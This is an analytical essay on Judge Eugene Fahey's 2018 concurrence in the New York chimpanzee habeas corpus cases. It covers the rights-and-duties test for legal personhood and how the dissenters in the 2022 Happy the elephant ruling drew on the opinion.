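# Judge Eugene Fahey's 2018 concurrence in the Tommy and Kiko chimpanzee cases

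## The chimpanzee cases and the test the courts applied

On May 8, 2018, the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, refused to hear an appeal on behalf of two captive chimpanzees, Tommy and Kiko. In a separate opinion in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery*, Judge Eugene Fahey (2018) agreed with the refusal but criticized the reason a lower court had given for rejecting Tommy's case. That court had held that a chimpanzee cannot be a legal person because it cannot bear legal duties. A legal person is any entity, such as a human or a corporation, that the law treats as able to hold rights, duties, or both. Fahey's opinion did not free the chimpanzees and had no binding force, but it has continued to figure in arguments about who or what can hold rights.

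### Tommy, Kiko and what their lawyers wanted

The Nonhuman Rights Project (NhRP), a US organisation that wants courts to treat some animals as persons instead of things, brought the cases. Tommy was its first client. Dave Sabo, a trainer, raised him from infancy and said Tommy had played a chimpanzee called Goliath in the 1987 film *Project X*. By 2013 Tommy lived in a cage inside a shed at a used-trailer business in Gloversville, New York. He had a television but no other chimpanzee for company, according to the NhRP's *Tommy*. His owner, Patrick Lavery, told a newspaper that Tommy liked being by himself. Kiko had also been a performer. His owners, Carmen and Christie Presti, kept him caged in a shopfront adjoining their house in Niagara Falls, and he was at least partly deaf. The NhRP's *Kiko* attributes the deafness to a trainer who hit him on the head after he bit an actor.

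None of this broke the law, and the NhRP did not claim that it did. In *People ex rel. Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery*, Presiding Justice Peters (2014) recorded that the organisation's counsel conceded at oral argument that Tommy's keepers complied with state and federal statutes. The NhRP wanted judges to declare the confinement itself unlawful and send the chimpanzees to a sanctuary, not to order bigger cages. Save the Chimps, a sanctuary in southern Florida, offered to take them.

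The NhRP chose habeas corpus, a court procedure for challenging a person's confinement and seeking release. The procedure suited the NhRP's purpose partly because New York's habeas statute, Article 70 of the state's civil practice rules, lets someone else petition on the confined person's behalf. The statute also leaves the word "person" undefined, so its meaning falls to the common law, which judges build up case by case and can therefore revise. In its annotations to Webber's *In re the Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc., on behalf of Tommy*, a 2017 ruling against it, the NhRP also pointed to *Somerset v. Stewart*, the English case in which Lord Mansfield called slavery odious, and to New York cases in which enslaved people used the writ to contest their status as things.

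The NhRP based its legal argument on autonomy, the ability to choose how to live one's life. Primatologists and psychologists swore in affidavits that chimpanzees are autonomous, and the NhRP argued that New York's commitments to liberty and equality protect any autonomous being. But Article 70 offers its remedy to a "person", so no court could grant the release without first deciding, or at least assuming, that a chimpanzee is one.

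### New York's courts

In New York, the Supreme Court is the trial court. The Appellate Division, which has four regional Departments, is above it, and the Court of Appeals is the state's highest court. A ruling by one Department binds trial courts throughout the state until their own Department or the Court of Appeals rules differently.

The Nonhuman Rights Project (NhRP) could appeal a refused petition to the Appellate Division as of right, but it needed a court's permission, called leave to appeal, to go further. Judges have granted leave where a question was of general public importance or statewide interest, and an NhRP filing lists examples. If leave is refused, the lower court's ruling stands, but the higher court has not decided who is right or endorsed the lower court's reasons.

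A concurrence is an opinion by a judge who agrees with the court's result and gives separate reasons. Later courts need not follow it, though they may find it persuasive. Five judges voted to refuse leave to appeal in 2018, and only Fahey gave his reasons. Two other judges took no part, including Judge Feinman, who had sat on the panel that ruled against the chimpanzees the year before. The NhRP believes that no judge of the court had written separately on a motion of this kind before.

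### From the first petitions to the ruling of June 2017

In early December 2013 the NhRP filed nearly identical petitions in three counties, one for Tommy, one for Kiko, and one for Hercules and Leo, two young males whom Stony Brook University kept for research on how primates move. Judges quickly rejected all three. Tommy's trial judge, Joseph Sise, heard the lawyers for an hour. He praised their argument and wished them luck, but held that Article 70 does not apply to chimpanzees. Kiko's judge, Ralph Boniello, said he was "not prepared to make that leap of faith." The judge in Hercules and Leo's case refused the petition without a hearing.

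The two appeals failed on different grounds. On December 4, 2014, five justices of the Appellate Division, Third Department, ruled unanimously against Tommy, holding that chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties and are therefore not persons entitled to habeas corpus. Four weeks later, in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Presti* (2015), the Fourth Department also ruled unanimously against Kiko, but it assumed for the sake of argument that he was a person. New York courts dismiss a habeas petition if winning it would not bring immediate release, and the justices read this one as a request to move Kiko from one place of confinement to a better one. Courts dismiss a prisoner's habeas petition for the same reason if he objects only to the conditions of his confinement.

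On the transfer point, the NhRP replies that someone who cannot look after himself must be released into someone else's care. It notes in its annotations that New York judges had long used the writ to move enslaved children, apprentices and incapacitated adults from one person's custody to another's.

The NhRP took some comfort from the Fourth Department's silence on duties, which it read as a refusal to adopt the Third Department's view. In *Human Responsibility, Not Legal Personhood, For Nonhuman Animals* (2015), the Pepperdine law professor Richard Cupp treats the Kiko ruling as a further obstacle that does not contradict the Tommy ruling. Cupp's reading is safer because a court that assumes a point for argument's sake has not decided it. The Court of Appeals could have settled the matter, but it refused leave to appeal in both cases on September 1, 2015.

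By then Hercules and Leo had been back in court, this time in Manhattan. Justice Barbara Jaffe (2015), in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Stanley*, ordered the university to come and justify the confinement, because earlier courts had lacked argument from both sides. Jaffe held that the NhRP had standing to bring the case and that the first refusal did not bar a second attempt. On personhood, though, the Third Department's ruling in Tommy's case was binding, and the petition failed. Cupp counted eighteen New York judges who had by then ruled against the suits. (Hercules and Leo did reach a sanctuary in 2018, but with their owners' consent and not by court order, as the Animal Legal Defense Fund's *Though Denied by New York Court of Appeals, Habeas Corpus Claim* reports.)

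The NhRP then filed second petitions in Manhattan, for Tommy in December 2015 and for Kiko in January 2016. To meet the Third Department's test, it submitted about sixty pages of new affidavits from Jane Goodall and five other experts. They said that chimpanzees carry duties, both among themselves and in groups they share with humans, and that they keep promises and ostracise those who break social norms. The NhRP still maintained that the ability to carry duties should not be necessary. Jaffe declined both petitions, finding that Tommy's was not sufficiently different from his first.

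While the appeal was pending, the NhRP also found an error in one of the Third Department's authorities. Peters had quoted *Black's Law Dictionary*, which quoted a treatise by John Salmond, to support the view that a person is a being capable of "rights and duties", but Salmond had written "rights or duties". The dictionary's editor promised to correct the error. The First Department refused to consider the correspondence.

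The court ruled on June 8, 2017, in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery*. Justice Troy Webber (2017), writing for five justices, began with procedure. The petitions were successive, meaning they were further habeas requests about the same confinement. A New York court may refuse a successive petition if an earlier court has determined the legality of the detention, the new petition presents no new ground, and the judge is satisfied that granting it would not serve the ends of justice. Webber found no new ground because the Third Department had never doubted that chimpanzees are clever and sociable, and more evidence of this did not address its reasoning.

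It is debatable how new the evidence was. The NhRP insists in its annotations that no 2013 affidavit addressed duties, since nobody could have foreseen the Third Department's rule. Yet the organisation had already claimed "some level of moral agency" for chimpanzees in its 2013 brief and cited an expert for it, though most of the detail in the later evidence was new. The NhRP's stronger objection in the annotations is that no earlier court had determined whether the confinement was lawful, which is the first thing the statute requires.

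Webber announced that the court would not address the merits, but then addressed them anyway. Webber endorsed the Third Department's view of duties and the Fourth Department's view of transfers, and wrote that the question of rights for animals is better suited to the legislature. The NhRP called all of this dicta, meaning remarks that were unnecessary to the result and bind no one.

By that point, neither chimpanzee stood to gain much. According to *Finding and Freeing Tommy the Chimpanzee*, by the Nonhuman Rights Project (NhRP), Michigan officials had approved Tommy's transfer to a roadside zoo in September 2015. He apparently died there in February 2022. Lauren Choplin's NhRP notice, *Two Announcements*, cited state records indicating that Kiko had died in 2016, which the organisation did not know when it asked for leave to appeal. The First Department refused in January 2018, and the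 NhRP took its request to the Court of Appeals.

### The case for the rights-and-duties test

In Tommy's case, the Third Department applied what can be called the rights-and-duties test, under which only a being able to bear legal duties can be a legal person and hold rights such as liberty. Peters noted that no animal had ever won habeas corpus but conceded that this did not settle the matter, because courts had extended the writ before.

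Peters relied instead on social contract theory and legal usage. Social contract theory holds that political society rests on an agreement in which members accept obligations and receive protection in return. On this view, rights are tied to responsibilities, so a being that cannot take on responsibilities is not a party to the agreement. As for legal usage, dictionaries, treatises and court decisions had described persons in terms of both rights and duties. Corporations fit that description because they have both. Peters wrote that chimpanzees cannot bear duties, and that "it is this incapability to bear any legal responsibilities and societal duties" that makes it inappropriate to give them a right to liberty.

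Peters drew the social contract point from two law review articles by Cupp. In November 2016 Cupp put the fullest defence of the test before the First Department as an amicus curiae, a non-party who offers the court an argument. In *Letter-Brief of Amicus Curiae Richard L. Cupp Jr*, he granted that chimpanzees, and perhaps ants, may have something like a sense of responsibility, but he argued that legal accountability is what counts. Legal accountability requires a moral agent, meaning a being that can choose to act as morality requires and can be held responsible. When a chimpanzee at the Los Angeles Zoo beat an infant chimpanzee to death in 2012, no prosecutor thought of bringing charges. Webber adopted the point and added that nobody had suggested a chimpanzee could be fit to stand trial. Laurence Tribe, a Harvard law professor who supported the NhRP, had brought up the animal trials of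 medieval Europe, and Webber answered that none of them took place in modern times or in New York.

Babies cannot stand trial either, and a comatose adult has no duties in practice, but both are legal persons. Peters addressed this in a footnote, writing that some humans are less able to bear duties than others, but "collectively, human beings possess the unique ability to bear legal responsibility." Webber similarly wrote that "these are still human beings, members of the human community."

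Cupp developed that answer. As he understands it, the test identifies a community in which moral agency is the norm, and everyone born into that community belongs to it without having to pass the test individually. He argues that denying rights to an infant or a woman with dementia would also harm the people close to them, such as a parent or child. Everyone has also been a child, and anyone may lose their mental faculties. He adds that the historical campaigns for the rights of children and of people with cognitive impairments appealed to their humanity, not to a measurement of their abilities. Nor, in his view, does each particular right need a matching duty. The connection between rights and duties is more fundamental, because it is part of the terms on which a society of mutually accountable people exists.

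The same reasoning covers corporations. Cupp argues that people create them as proxies for humans' rights and duties. Webber likewise traced a corporation's rights to those of its shareholders, and dismissed the legal personality of a New Zealand river as irrelevant to New York.

Cupp also worries that if judges grant personhood to chimpanzees because of their mental abilities, people may come to think that personhood depends on those abilities, and the humans who have the least of them could slowly lose protection. He accepts that the NhRP doesn't intend this. His prediction is about how attitudes might change over many years, and he has no example of it happening. But he could quote Tribe, who in 2001 expressed great admiration for the project of the NhRP's president, Steven Wise, while warning of "genocidal and horrific" possibilities once the rights of infants and the comatose become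 a matter of choice. Cupp also doubts that personhood would stop at chimpanzees. Most animals have some degree of autonomy, and advocates who care more about suffering than intelligence would have good reason to seek personhood for other species.

He thinks the law should treat animals better, but he would keep it focused on human responsibility, with stronger welfare statutes and better enforcement. His best example is cruelty law. In 1990 only six states made serious cruelty to animals a felony. South Dakota became the last of the fifty to do so in 2014, and no state had to declare an animal a person to make the change. Peters made a similar point about New York, where the law punishes torturing, abandoning or starving animals and, with some exceptions, forbids keeping primates as pets. Peters's view was that if those statutes left Tommy in his shed, the NhRP should take the matter to the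 Legislature.

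## What Judge Fahey argued, step by step

### Why he agreed with the result

In his solo concurrence in *In the Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc., on Behalf of Tommy*, Fahey (2018) agreed on procedural grounds with the court's refusal to hear the appeal. He wrote that if the court took the appeal, he would most likely vote to affirm under section 7003(b) of the civil practice rules, which covers successive petitions.

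He wrote one sentence on this and did not explain how the petitions met the section's conditions. One condition, that granting the writ would not serve the ends of justice, fits badly with the rest of his concurrence. Four pages later he called the courts' approach "a refusal to confront a manifest injustice." Perhaps he thought the trial judge was entitled to decide for herself whether the writ would serve justice and that a higher court should leave her decision alone, but he did not say so.

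The rest of Fahey's seven-page concurrence discusses the merits, which he insisted the court had not decided. He thought judges would eventually have to decide whether habeas corpus can free an animal, and whether the law should treat such an animal as a person or as property.

### The dictionary definitions

Fahey started with dictionaries because the lower courts had. The tenth edition of Black's Law Dictionary counts any entity as a person if the law recognises it "as having most of the rights and duties of a human being", and Fahey found a similar entry in the Oxford English Dictionary. Peters had used the Black's definition in 2014. The passage from that ruling reproduced by the BMJ includes the example "(such as a corporation)", which Fahey replaced with an ellipsis.

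Fahey did not dispute these definitions. The NhRP objected to a different line in Black's, the quotation from Salmond's treatise, and its objection is correct. Stein's 2017 *Notice of Motion for Leave to File Response of Editor-in-Chief* attached scans of the treatise's 1947 edition, which has "or" where Black's printed "and". Lo's *What Is A Legal Person?* reported in 2019 that the eleventh edition of Black's had the right wording, and Soderberg cites that edition for "rights or duties" in the *Vermont Journal of Environmental Law*. John Chipman Gray, the 2014 ruling's other authority, had also written that someone with rights but no duties is a person.

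The correction helps the chimpanzees less than the NhRP suggests. Lo calls the misquotation a fundamental error at the heart of the 2014 ruling, but Peters also relied on social contract theory, which the correction doesn't affect. And on the next page of the scans, Salmond wrote that beasts are "merely things", as incapable of legal rights as of legal duties, because the law does not recognise their interests. That passage makes him an awkward source for the NhRP to cite, though it doesn't show that the law must stay as it was, since he was describing the law as he found it and described slaves in slave-owning systems the same way.

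The correction also does not affect the definition Fahey quoted, where "rights and duties" is the dictionary's own wording. He did not mention the misquotation, and his argument does not depend on it.

### Infants, comatose adults and moral patients

Three law professors who filed briefs, Laurence Tribe, Justin Marceau and Samuel Wiseman, had questioned the claim that chimpanzees cannot bear duties. Fahey left that question open. He argued that even if chimpanzees cannot bear duties, neither can infants or comatose adults, yet nobody thinks it improper to seek habeas corpus for one's infant child or for a parent with dementia. He cited a New York case for each example, from 1875 and 1996. So habeas corpus can protect a being that cannot bear duties.

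If the rights-and-duties test applies to each individual separately, this one counterexample is enough to refute it. But the argument shows only that being unable to bear duties doesn't rule out a right to liberty, not that a chimpanzee has one.

Fahey then stated the point more generally, using a distinction from the philosopher Tom Regan's *The Case for Animal Rights*. Regan separates moral agents, the beings Cupp's argument is about, from moral patients, beings that can be wronged. Most adults are both, while a baby is only a patient. The distinction is directly relevant to the 2014 ruling, in which Peters had described rights as "connected to moral agency". Fahey concluded that a patient who is not an agent "may have the right to redress wrongs." The "may" is important because someone could agree that Tommy was wronged and still think the answer was to prosecute his owner under a stronger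 cruelty law, without giving Tommy a right of his own.

Wise, in *The Struggle for the Legal Rights of Nonhuman Animals Begins*, reaches the same conclusion about duties with an argument Fahey did not use. Wesley Hohfeld, a Yale law professor, showed in 1913 that lawyers use the word "right" for several different things. One is a claim, which always comes with a duty on somebody else. If a lender has a claim to be repaid, the borrower has a duty to pay. Another is an immunity, which means that somebody else lacks a legal power. Wise gives freedom from enslavement as an example, and argues that the liberty protected by habeas corpus is also an immunity, so the chimpanzee's ability to bear duties is irrelevant. One could object that a right not to be caged looks more like a claim against the person holding the chimpanzee, but this makes little difference here, because the duty that matches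 a claim also falls on the other party.

Seventeen philosophers attacked the remaining argument, based on the social contract, in a brief to the Court of Appeals in February 2018. Andrews, Comstock and colleagues (2018) point out in *Proposed Brief by Amici Curiae Philosophers in Support of the Petitioner-Appellant* that Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau all thought people had natural rights before any social contract and gave some of them up by entering one. On that view, the contract turns persons into citizens but does not create persons, so a chimpanzee left out of it would miss out only on citizenship. This is a good reply to Peters, who had presented the contract as a principle behind the American system of government, but a weaker one to Cupp, who can defend a modern version of the contract without agreeing with Rousseau.

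### Whether species is doing the work

The 2017 court had excused infants from the duties test because they are members of the human community. Fahey inferred that the ruling rested on "nothing more than the premise" that chimpanzees are not human. Infants and chimpanzees both fail the test, so if infants are excused only because they are human, the outcome depends on species rather than duties.

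This is a fair reading of Webber's sentence, but it is less fair to the best version of the argument, Cupp's, which relies on accountability being the norm among humans. Fahey did not discuss that version or Peters's footnote on collective responsibility.

Andrews and colleagues ask what "human community" means. If it just means *Homo sapiens*, they argue, the courts are relying on species again, which is "at best a heuristic" for moral status. The abilities or relationships typical of a species might matter morally, but then those are what count, and some humans will lack them or some animals will have them. If "community" means people who depend on and care for one another, then Tommy and Kiko belong to it, because humans brought them in and they rely on humans for food and shelter. The argument against relying on species is stronger than the argument about dependence and care, which would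 also make most pets members of the human community and so would not reassure a court worried about how far personhood would extend.

Fahey agreed that every human being has intrinsic dignity. He also cited *Boumediene v. Bush*, the 2008 Supreme Court decision on detainees at Guantánamo Bay, for the principle that habeas corpus in US territory does not depend on citizenship. But he wrote that "we should not lower the status of other highly intelligent species."

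### The question he would ask instead

Fahey proposed asking whether a chimpanzee has the right to liberty that habeas corpus protects, instead of whether he or she fits the definition of a person or has the same rights and duties as a human. The table compares Fahey's question with the two versions of the courts' test. The entry for corporations in the last column is an inference, since Fahey did not discuss them.

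| | Person if able to bear duties | Same test, with an exception for members of the human community | Fahey's question: does it have the right to liberty protected by habeas corpus? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Infant | No | Yes, by the exception | Yes |
| Comatose adult | No | Yes, by the exception | Yes |
| Corporation | Yes | Yes | Presumably not, as it has no body to confine |
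| Chimpanzee | No | No | Undecided; it depends on what chimpanzees are like |

Both versions of the test are for deciding whether something is a person at all, whereas Fahey asked about a single right. A corporation illustrates the difference, since it can own property and owe taxes without having any use for habeas corpus. Wise quotes a treatise edited by the English lawyer Peter Birks to make a similar point, that a court that calls something a person for one purpose has not given it every right a person can have.

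Fahey would answer his question by looking at the "intrinsic nature of chimpanzees as a species." He summarised the affidavits, in which primatologists said that chimpanzees remember the past and plan for the future. They make tools to catch insects, recognise themselves in mirrors and on television, and can communicate in sign language. They show compassion and depression when a member of their community dies, and they have a sense of humour.

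Fahey also accepted the point in the philosophers' brief that chimpanzees are autonomous, but he did not adopt its conclusion that they are therefore persons. The bioethicist Tom Beauchamp and the psychologist Victoria Wobber count an action as autonomous if the individual initiates it intentionally, with adequate information and free of controlling influences. Andrews and colleagues argue that chimpanzees act intentionally when they plan, and that they gain adequate information when they learn their way around complicated physical and social surroundings. Whether they are free of controlling influences depends on where they live. Kant's standard is stricter because it requires abstract reflection on principles, but the philosophers note that adults seldom reflect like that before acting and young children can't.

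Fahey called the evidence "unrebutted", which was true but means less than it seems to, because nobody had been required to rebut it. The trial judge had declined to sign the orders that would have made the owners justify the confinement. A contested hearing could have tested some of the claims, such as the one about sign language.

Fahey then wrote that to treat a chimpanzee as having no right to liberty is to regard it as "a mere resource for human use", with no worth of its own. He urged courts to consider instead whether it has what Regan called inherent value. His first claim went further than his evidence allowed, because a legislature can deny an animal habeas corpus and still forbid its owner to torture or starve it. Fahey could draw a reply from Salmond's treatise, where hurting an animal might wrong its owner or society, but "it is no wrong to the beast." If cruelty laws protect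 only owners and society, Fahey has a point. But many people support them for the animals' own sake, and he gave no reason to think that the law can recognise an animal's worth only by giving it a right to liberty.

### Moving from a cage to a sanctuary

Fahey also disagreed with the 2017 court about transfers. He thought it had misread the case it relied on, the New York Court of Appeals' *People ex rel. Dawson v. Smith* (1986). Earvin Dawson, a prisoner at Attica, was serving 24 months in a special housing unit after a disciplinary hearing. He sought habeas corpus, arguing that the state had never properly filed the regulations under which he was punished. He lost because he sought only to move from one part of the prison to another.

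The judges contrasted Dawson's case with the New York Court of Appeals' *People ex rel. Brown v. Johnston* (1961), in which an Attica prisoner challenged his transfer to a state hospital for prisoners declared insane. They explained that Brown had been right to use habeas corpus because the hospital was "separate and different in nature" from the prison and his sentence did not authorise holding him there. Two of the seven judges in *Dawson* dissented because they thought solitary confinement, which for Dawson meant 23 hours a day in a cell, was different in nature too.

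Fahey read *Dawson* as allowing habeas corpus for a move to a different kind of institution, and thought the chimpanzees were asking for such a move. "Misreading" is a harsh word for what the 2017 court did, because Webber had quoted the same passage about Brown but found the chimpanzees more like Dawson. Fahey also slightly rearranged the passage, since the words "separate and different in nature" describe the hospital Brown wanted to leave, not the place he wanted to go.

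Fahey still has the better analogy. Brown would have gone back to prison if he had won, so the court evidently did not require complete freedom. And moving from a shed in Gloversville to a sanctuary in Florida is hardly a transfer within one institution. Andrews and colleagues reported that the sanctuary, Save the Chimps, had 248 chimpanzees living on twelve three-acre islands.

Fahey did not address one difference between Brown's case and the chimpanzees'. In Brown's case, the judges could check his sentence to see where the state was allowed to hold him. No sentence limits where an owner can keep a chimpanzee, so a court must decide whether the chimpanzee has a right to liberty before it can call the confinement unauthorised.

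### Persons, things and the refusal in 2015

Near the end of the opinion, Fahey rejected the choice between person and thing that the cases had been built around. He wrote that whether a being can seek its freedom through habeas corpus should not be a "simple either/or proposition." He also wrote that humans and chimpanzees are on a continuum and share at least 96% of their DNA.

He then turned to his own earlier vote. According to Wise, Fahey was one of the judges who voted in 2015 to refuse leave to appeal in the first two cases. The refusal was not unusual, since the court accepts only about 5% of such requests. But Fahey wrote that he had since "struggled with whether this was the right decision" and still questioned it. Wise describes this as public regret, but Fahey expressed something closer to doubt.

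Fahey's doubt about the 2015 decision is consistent with his vote in 2018. The first petitions were not successive, so the court could have considered their merits without the procedural obstacle that he thought would defeat the second ones. The judges helped create that obstacle when they refused leave to appeal in 2015.

In his last sentence, Fahey grants that it "may be arguable" that a chimpanzee is not a person, but says "there is no doubt that it is not merely a thing."

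### Problems with the argument

That sentence creates a problem for his own proposal, because the statute he quoted offers the writ to "a person illegally imprisoned", and a trial judge who answered yes to Fahey's question would still have to apply that statute. In 2022 the same court's majority denied the writ to Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo, partly because she is not a "person", according to the ruling as quoted in the New York Appellate Digest (2022).

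The best defence of Fahey is that he was asking about rights before personhood. On Salmond's definition, any being with a legal right is a person. So if a court finds that a chimpanzee has the right to liberty, the chimpanzee is a person at least for the purposes of that right, and the statute applies. Fahey did not cite *Byrn*, a 1972 abortion case that would have helped him and that Wise relies on heavily. In it, the Court of Appeals treated legal personality as a policy decision and not a matter of biology. But this defence works only if a being with the right counts as a person, which Fahey's last sentence leaves in doubt.

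Fahey may instead have had in mind a status between person and thing. Andrews, Comstock and 11 of the other philosophers discuss this possibility in *Chimpanzee Rights*, a book based on their brief, and some of them would rather stop using the word "person" altogether. The book's example is France, which recognised animals as sentient living beings in its civil code in 2015 but continued to treat them as property. The philosophers also worry that governments could one day move some humans into this intermediate category. Fahey did not propose such a category, and it would not have helped Tommy unless it included access to habeas corpus.

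Fahey's use of species is another difficulty. He faulted the 2017 court for drawing a line around one species, yet he made the answer to his own question depend on the nature of chimpanzees "as a species", and none of the evidence he listed is specifically about Tommy or Kiko. This is not quite a contradiction, because the 2017 court treated being human as what qualifies someone for the right, while Fahey could treat being a chimpanzee as good evidence of the abilities that matter. But if a chimpanzee with severe brain damage kept its right to liberty because chimpanzees are normally autonomous, Fahey would be reasoning much as Cupp does when he argues that infants are persons because humans are normally accountable. The two would then disagree about whether the trait that matters is autonomy or accountability, and Fahey did not argue for choosing autonomy.

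Fahey also did not say which of the abilities on his list are necessary, how much of them a being needs, or whether elephants or dogs would qualify. Andrews and colleagues doubt that anyone can draw a minimum line without being arbitrary. They may be right, but that leaves a trial judge with little to work with. Humans don't have to meet any threshold in Fahey's scheme, because he grants them the right on the basis of dignity. This protects infants and comatose adults, but it means he applies different standards to humans and other animals.

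A chimpanzee with a right to liberty might still lose its case, because habeas corpus frees only those whose confinement is unlawful. Fahey wrote of "arbitrary cruelties and enforced detentions" but did not explain what would make a detention arbitrary, or how much weight an owner's property rights should have. He never wrote that Tommy and Kiko should go free. He also did not answer the 2017 court's closing point, that rights for animals are a matter for the legislature. He called the question a "deep dilemma of ethics and policy", a description that a judge who wanted to leave it to legislators might also have used.

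## How later judges used or rejected the opinion

The question came back, as Fahey had expected, in 2021, when the New York Court of Appeals gave the NhRP leave to appeal on behalf of Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo. Fahey had retired by the time the court ruled in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. James J. Breheny* on June 14, 2022. Chief Judge DiFiore wrote the opinion denying habeas corpus, and four other judges joined it. Judges Rowan Wilson and Jenny Rivera dissented, and both drew on Fahey's concurrence. The majority ignored the concurrence and cited the 2018 refusal of leave only as part of the litigation's history.

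### Happy and the lower courts

Happy was captured in the wild at about a year old and had lived at the Bronx Zoo since 1977. In 2002 two other elephants attacked her companion, Grumpy, whom the zoo euthanised because of the injuries. A later companion fell ill and the zoo euthanised her too. From 2006 Happy lived alone, in an enclosure next to an elephant she did not get along with. As in the chimpanzee cases, the NhRP did not dispute that her keepers complied with every statute. It wanted a court to send her to a sanctuary. The zoo's chief veterinarian replied that a move would seriously endanger her health.

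The trial judge, Justice Tuitt, held a three-day hearing and ruled in February 2020. In words close to Fahey's last sentence, Tuitt wrote that Happy was "more than just a legal thing, or property" and "may be entitled to liberty." But Appellate Division rulings bound the trial court, so Tuitt "regrettably" dismissed the petition.

The First Department rejected an appeal because its judges thought that only humans could use habeas corpus. Fahey had inferred in 2018 that the same court's ruling against Tommy and Kiko really rested on species, and the court now stated its rule explicitly in terms of species.

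### The majority's case

DiFiore began with the purpose of habeas corpus, which is to have a judge decide whether a detention is legal. The judge does not measure the prisoner's intelligence or autonomy, so evidence that elephants have these qualities, which nobody seriously disputed, could not qualify Happy for the writ. The writ protects humans "because they are humans with certain fundamental liberty rights recognized by law," and so covers every human being without testing anyone. DiFiore pointed out that even Wilson would not use an intelligence test to decide which humans have rights, and she thought it dangerous to let judges interpret science to decide who deserves liberty.

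DiFiore relied less on the rights-and-duties test than the 2014 ruling had. She wrote that personhood is "often connected" with the capacity for duties, and that animals cannot bear them "neither individually nor collectively." The word "collectively" recalls the 2014 footnote about infants, but DiFiore did not discuss infants or answer Fahey's argument about them. She also cited the eleventh edition of Black's Law Dictionary, which helps her less than the tenth would have because it corrected the Salmond quotation to "rights or duties."

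DiFiore gave more space to consequences. She argued that if autonomous animals have a right to liberty, then farming, medical research, pet ownership and the use of service animals would all come into question. She also argued that judges would have no clear standard for deciding which species qualify, who may sue for them, what makes a confinement unjust or when release is feasible. She asked about dolphins and dogs, and about cows, pigs and chickens, which farmers often keep in far tighter confinement than Happy's.

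She thought such questions belonged to the legislature, which had already passed laws against cruelty, allowed trusts for pets and told divorce courts to consider a pet's interests. Because of these protections, she wrote, the law already recognises that animals "are not the equivalent of 'things' or 'objects.'"

Wilson read that remark as an echo of Fahey, and it may be one, though DiFiore supported it with statutes. Either way, she denied the writ while holding that Happy was neither a person nor a thing, a position fully consistent with Fahey's last sentence.

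### What the dissenters took from Fahey

Wilson used the concurrence in three places, first citing Fahey's remark that a chimpanzee is not merely a thing. He then argued that whether Happy is a person is irrelevant, and that the court should ask whether the law ought to give an elephant with her qualities certain rights through habeas corpus. Fahey had proposed a similar question, but Wilson also addressed an obstacle Fahey had left in place, the word "person" in New York's habeas statute. Wilson argued that the statute governs only procedure and that its drafters left judges to decide when the writ is available. DiFiore agreed that legislation cannot curtail the writ. If that is right, a judge could give an elephant a hearing without first finding that she is a "person" under the statute.

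In his seventh footnote, Wilson quoted Fahey's sentence about infants and comatose adults to argue against the social contract theory behind the duties test. He then answered the objection that infants belong to the human species. He wrote that a contract binds those who consent to it, and that the theory does not say members of a species can consent for one another. In his view, the courts had confused the ability to confer rights with the ability to hold them, since people can confer rights on elephants even though elephants can't confer rights on anyone.

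Wilson gave the example of the bald eagle, which a federal statute forbids people to capture or kill without a permit. He concluded that the eagle has a right not to be captured. That step is open to question, because people might owe the duty not to capture it to the public and not to the eagle. DiFiore answered more narrowly that protective statutes don't automatically create a right to liberty.

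Wilson returned to Fahey on the last page of his dissent, quoting Fahey's question of whether an animal that "thinks and plans and appreciates life as human beings do" has a right to the law's protection. He was worried about how the majority's answer affected the animal, but more worried about what it showed about people's capacity for compassion.

Rivera relied on Fahey more heavily. She opened with his statement that the issue "speaks to our relationship with all the life around us" and called him prescient for seeing that the court would have to decide it. She presented her conclusion as an answer to his question. She quoted his line that "we should not lower the status of other highly intelligent species" to make clear that she was not putting elephants on an equal footing with humans. She applied his phrase "a mere resource for human use" to the zoo's display of Happy to passengers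 on a monorail. She also cited him on the flexibility of the writ and on his reading of *Dawson*, the prison transfer case.

Judge Rivera went well beyond Fahey's opinion. She argued that an autonomous animal has a right to live free of a captivity that serves no purpose except to degrade life, and she would have granted the writ and sent Happy to the sanctuary. Wilson wanted only a hearing, which the zoo might still have won.

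Both dissenters also paid more attention to the individual animal than Fahey had. Wilson asked what the evidence showed about Happy and her enclosure, and noted that she was the first elephant to recognise herself in a mirror. This made their argument more concrete, but most of the expert evidence was still about elephants in general, and DiFiore noted that the NhRP's original experts had said nothing about Happy's own circumstances or care.

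### Whether being human is a reason

Rivera called the majority's central sentence "question begging in its purest form." The majority reasoned that humans have the right because they are human and elephants lack it because they are not, without explaining why the difference matters. Wills (2022), in *Case Commentary*, describes the NhRP's related argument that denying an autonomous being liberty merely because of its species conflicts with the common law's commitment to equality.

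The charge of circularity is partly fair. DiFiore's sentence isn't circular as a description of whom the law has protected so far, and no US court had ever granted an animal the writ. But the NhRP was asking the court to change the law, and describing the existing law can't show that it should stay the same. Her better reason is that a rule based on species spares humans with severe cognitive disabilities from having to prove anything. That is a good reason to give every human the writ, but it doesn't follow that nobody else should have it. Fahey had already combined equal dignity for all humans with a possible right for chimpanzees. The difficulty is that someone must then say how a nonhuman qualifies.

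### One right or personhood

The dissenters thought the court could recognise a single right, but DiFiore treated the request as one for legal personhood, which she thought would have consequences that no court could limit to one elephant.

Her discussion of corporations gives some support to the idea of separating rights. Federal courts have denied corporations habeas corpus because nobody can hold a corporation in custody, so a legal person can lack this right. Wilson needed to show the converse, that a being can have the right without already being a legal person, and he looked for support in the history of slavery and marriage. English and American judges had heard habeas petitions for enslaved people, whom the law treated as property, and for wives, whose legal existence the law merged with their husbands'.

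DiFiore replied that all of them were human beings and called the comparison "odious". Wilson's dissent began with Ota Benga, a Mbuti man whom the Bronx Zoo exhibited in its monkey house in 1906. He argued that saying plainly that animals are not humans would help avoid such comparisons. Rivera likewise insisted that she was describing how flexible the writ had been, not equating anyone with an elephant.

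The Michigan judge Ackerman (2025) later made a stronger reply in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC*, pointing out that the US Constitution referred to enslaved people as "other Persons" when it counted three fifths of them for representation in Congress. On this view, the writ never had to reach beyond persons, because enslaved people were already persons and slavery failed to honour that. The example also shows that the law could treat the same human being as a person for one purpose and as property for another, which is some evidence for the dissenters' claim that legal status need not be all or nothing.

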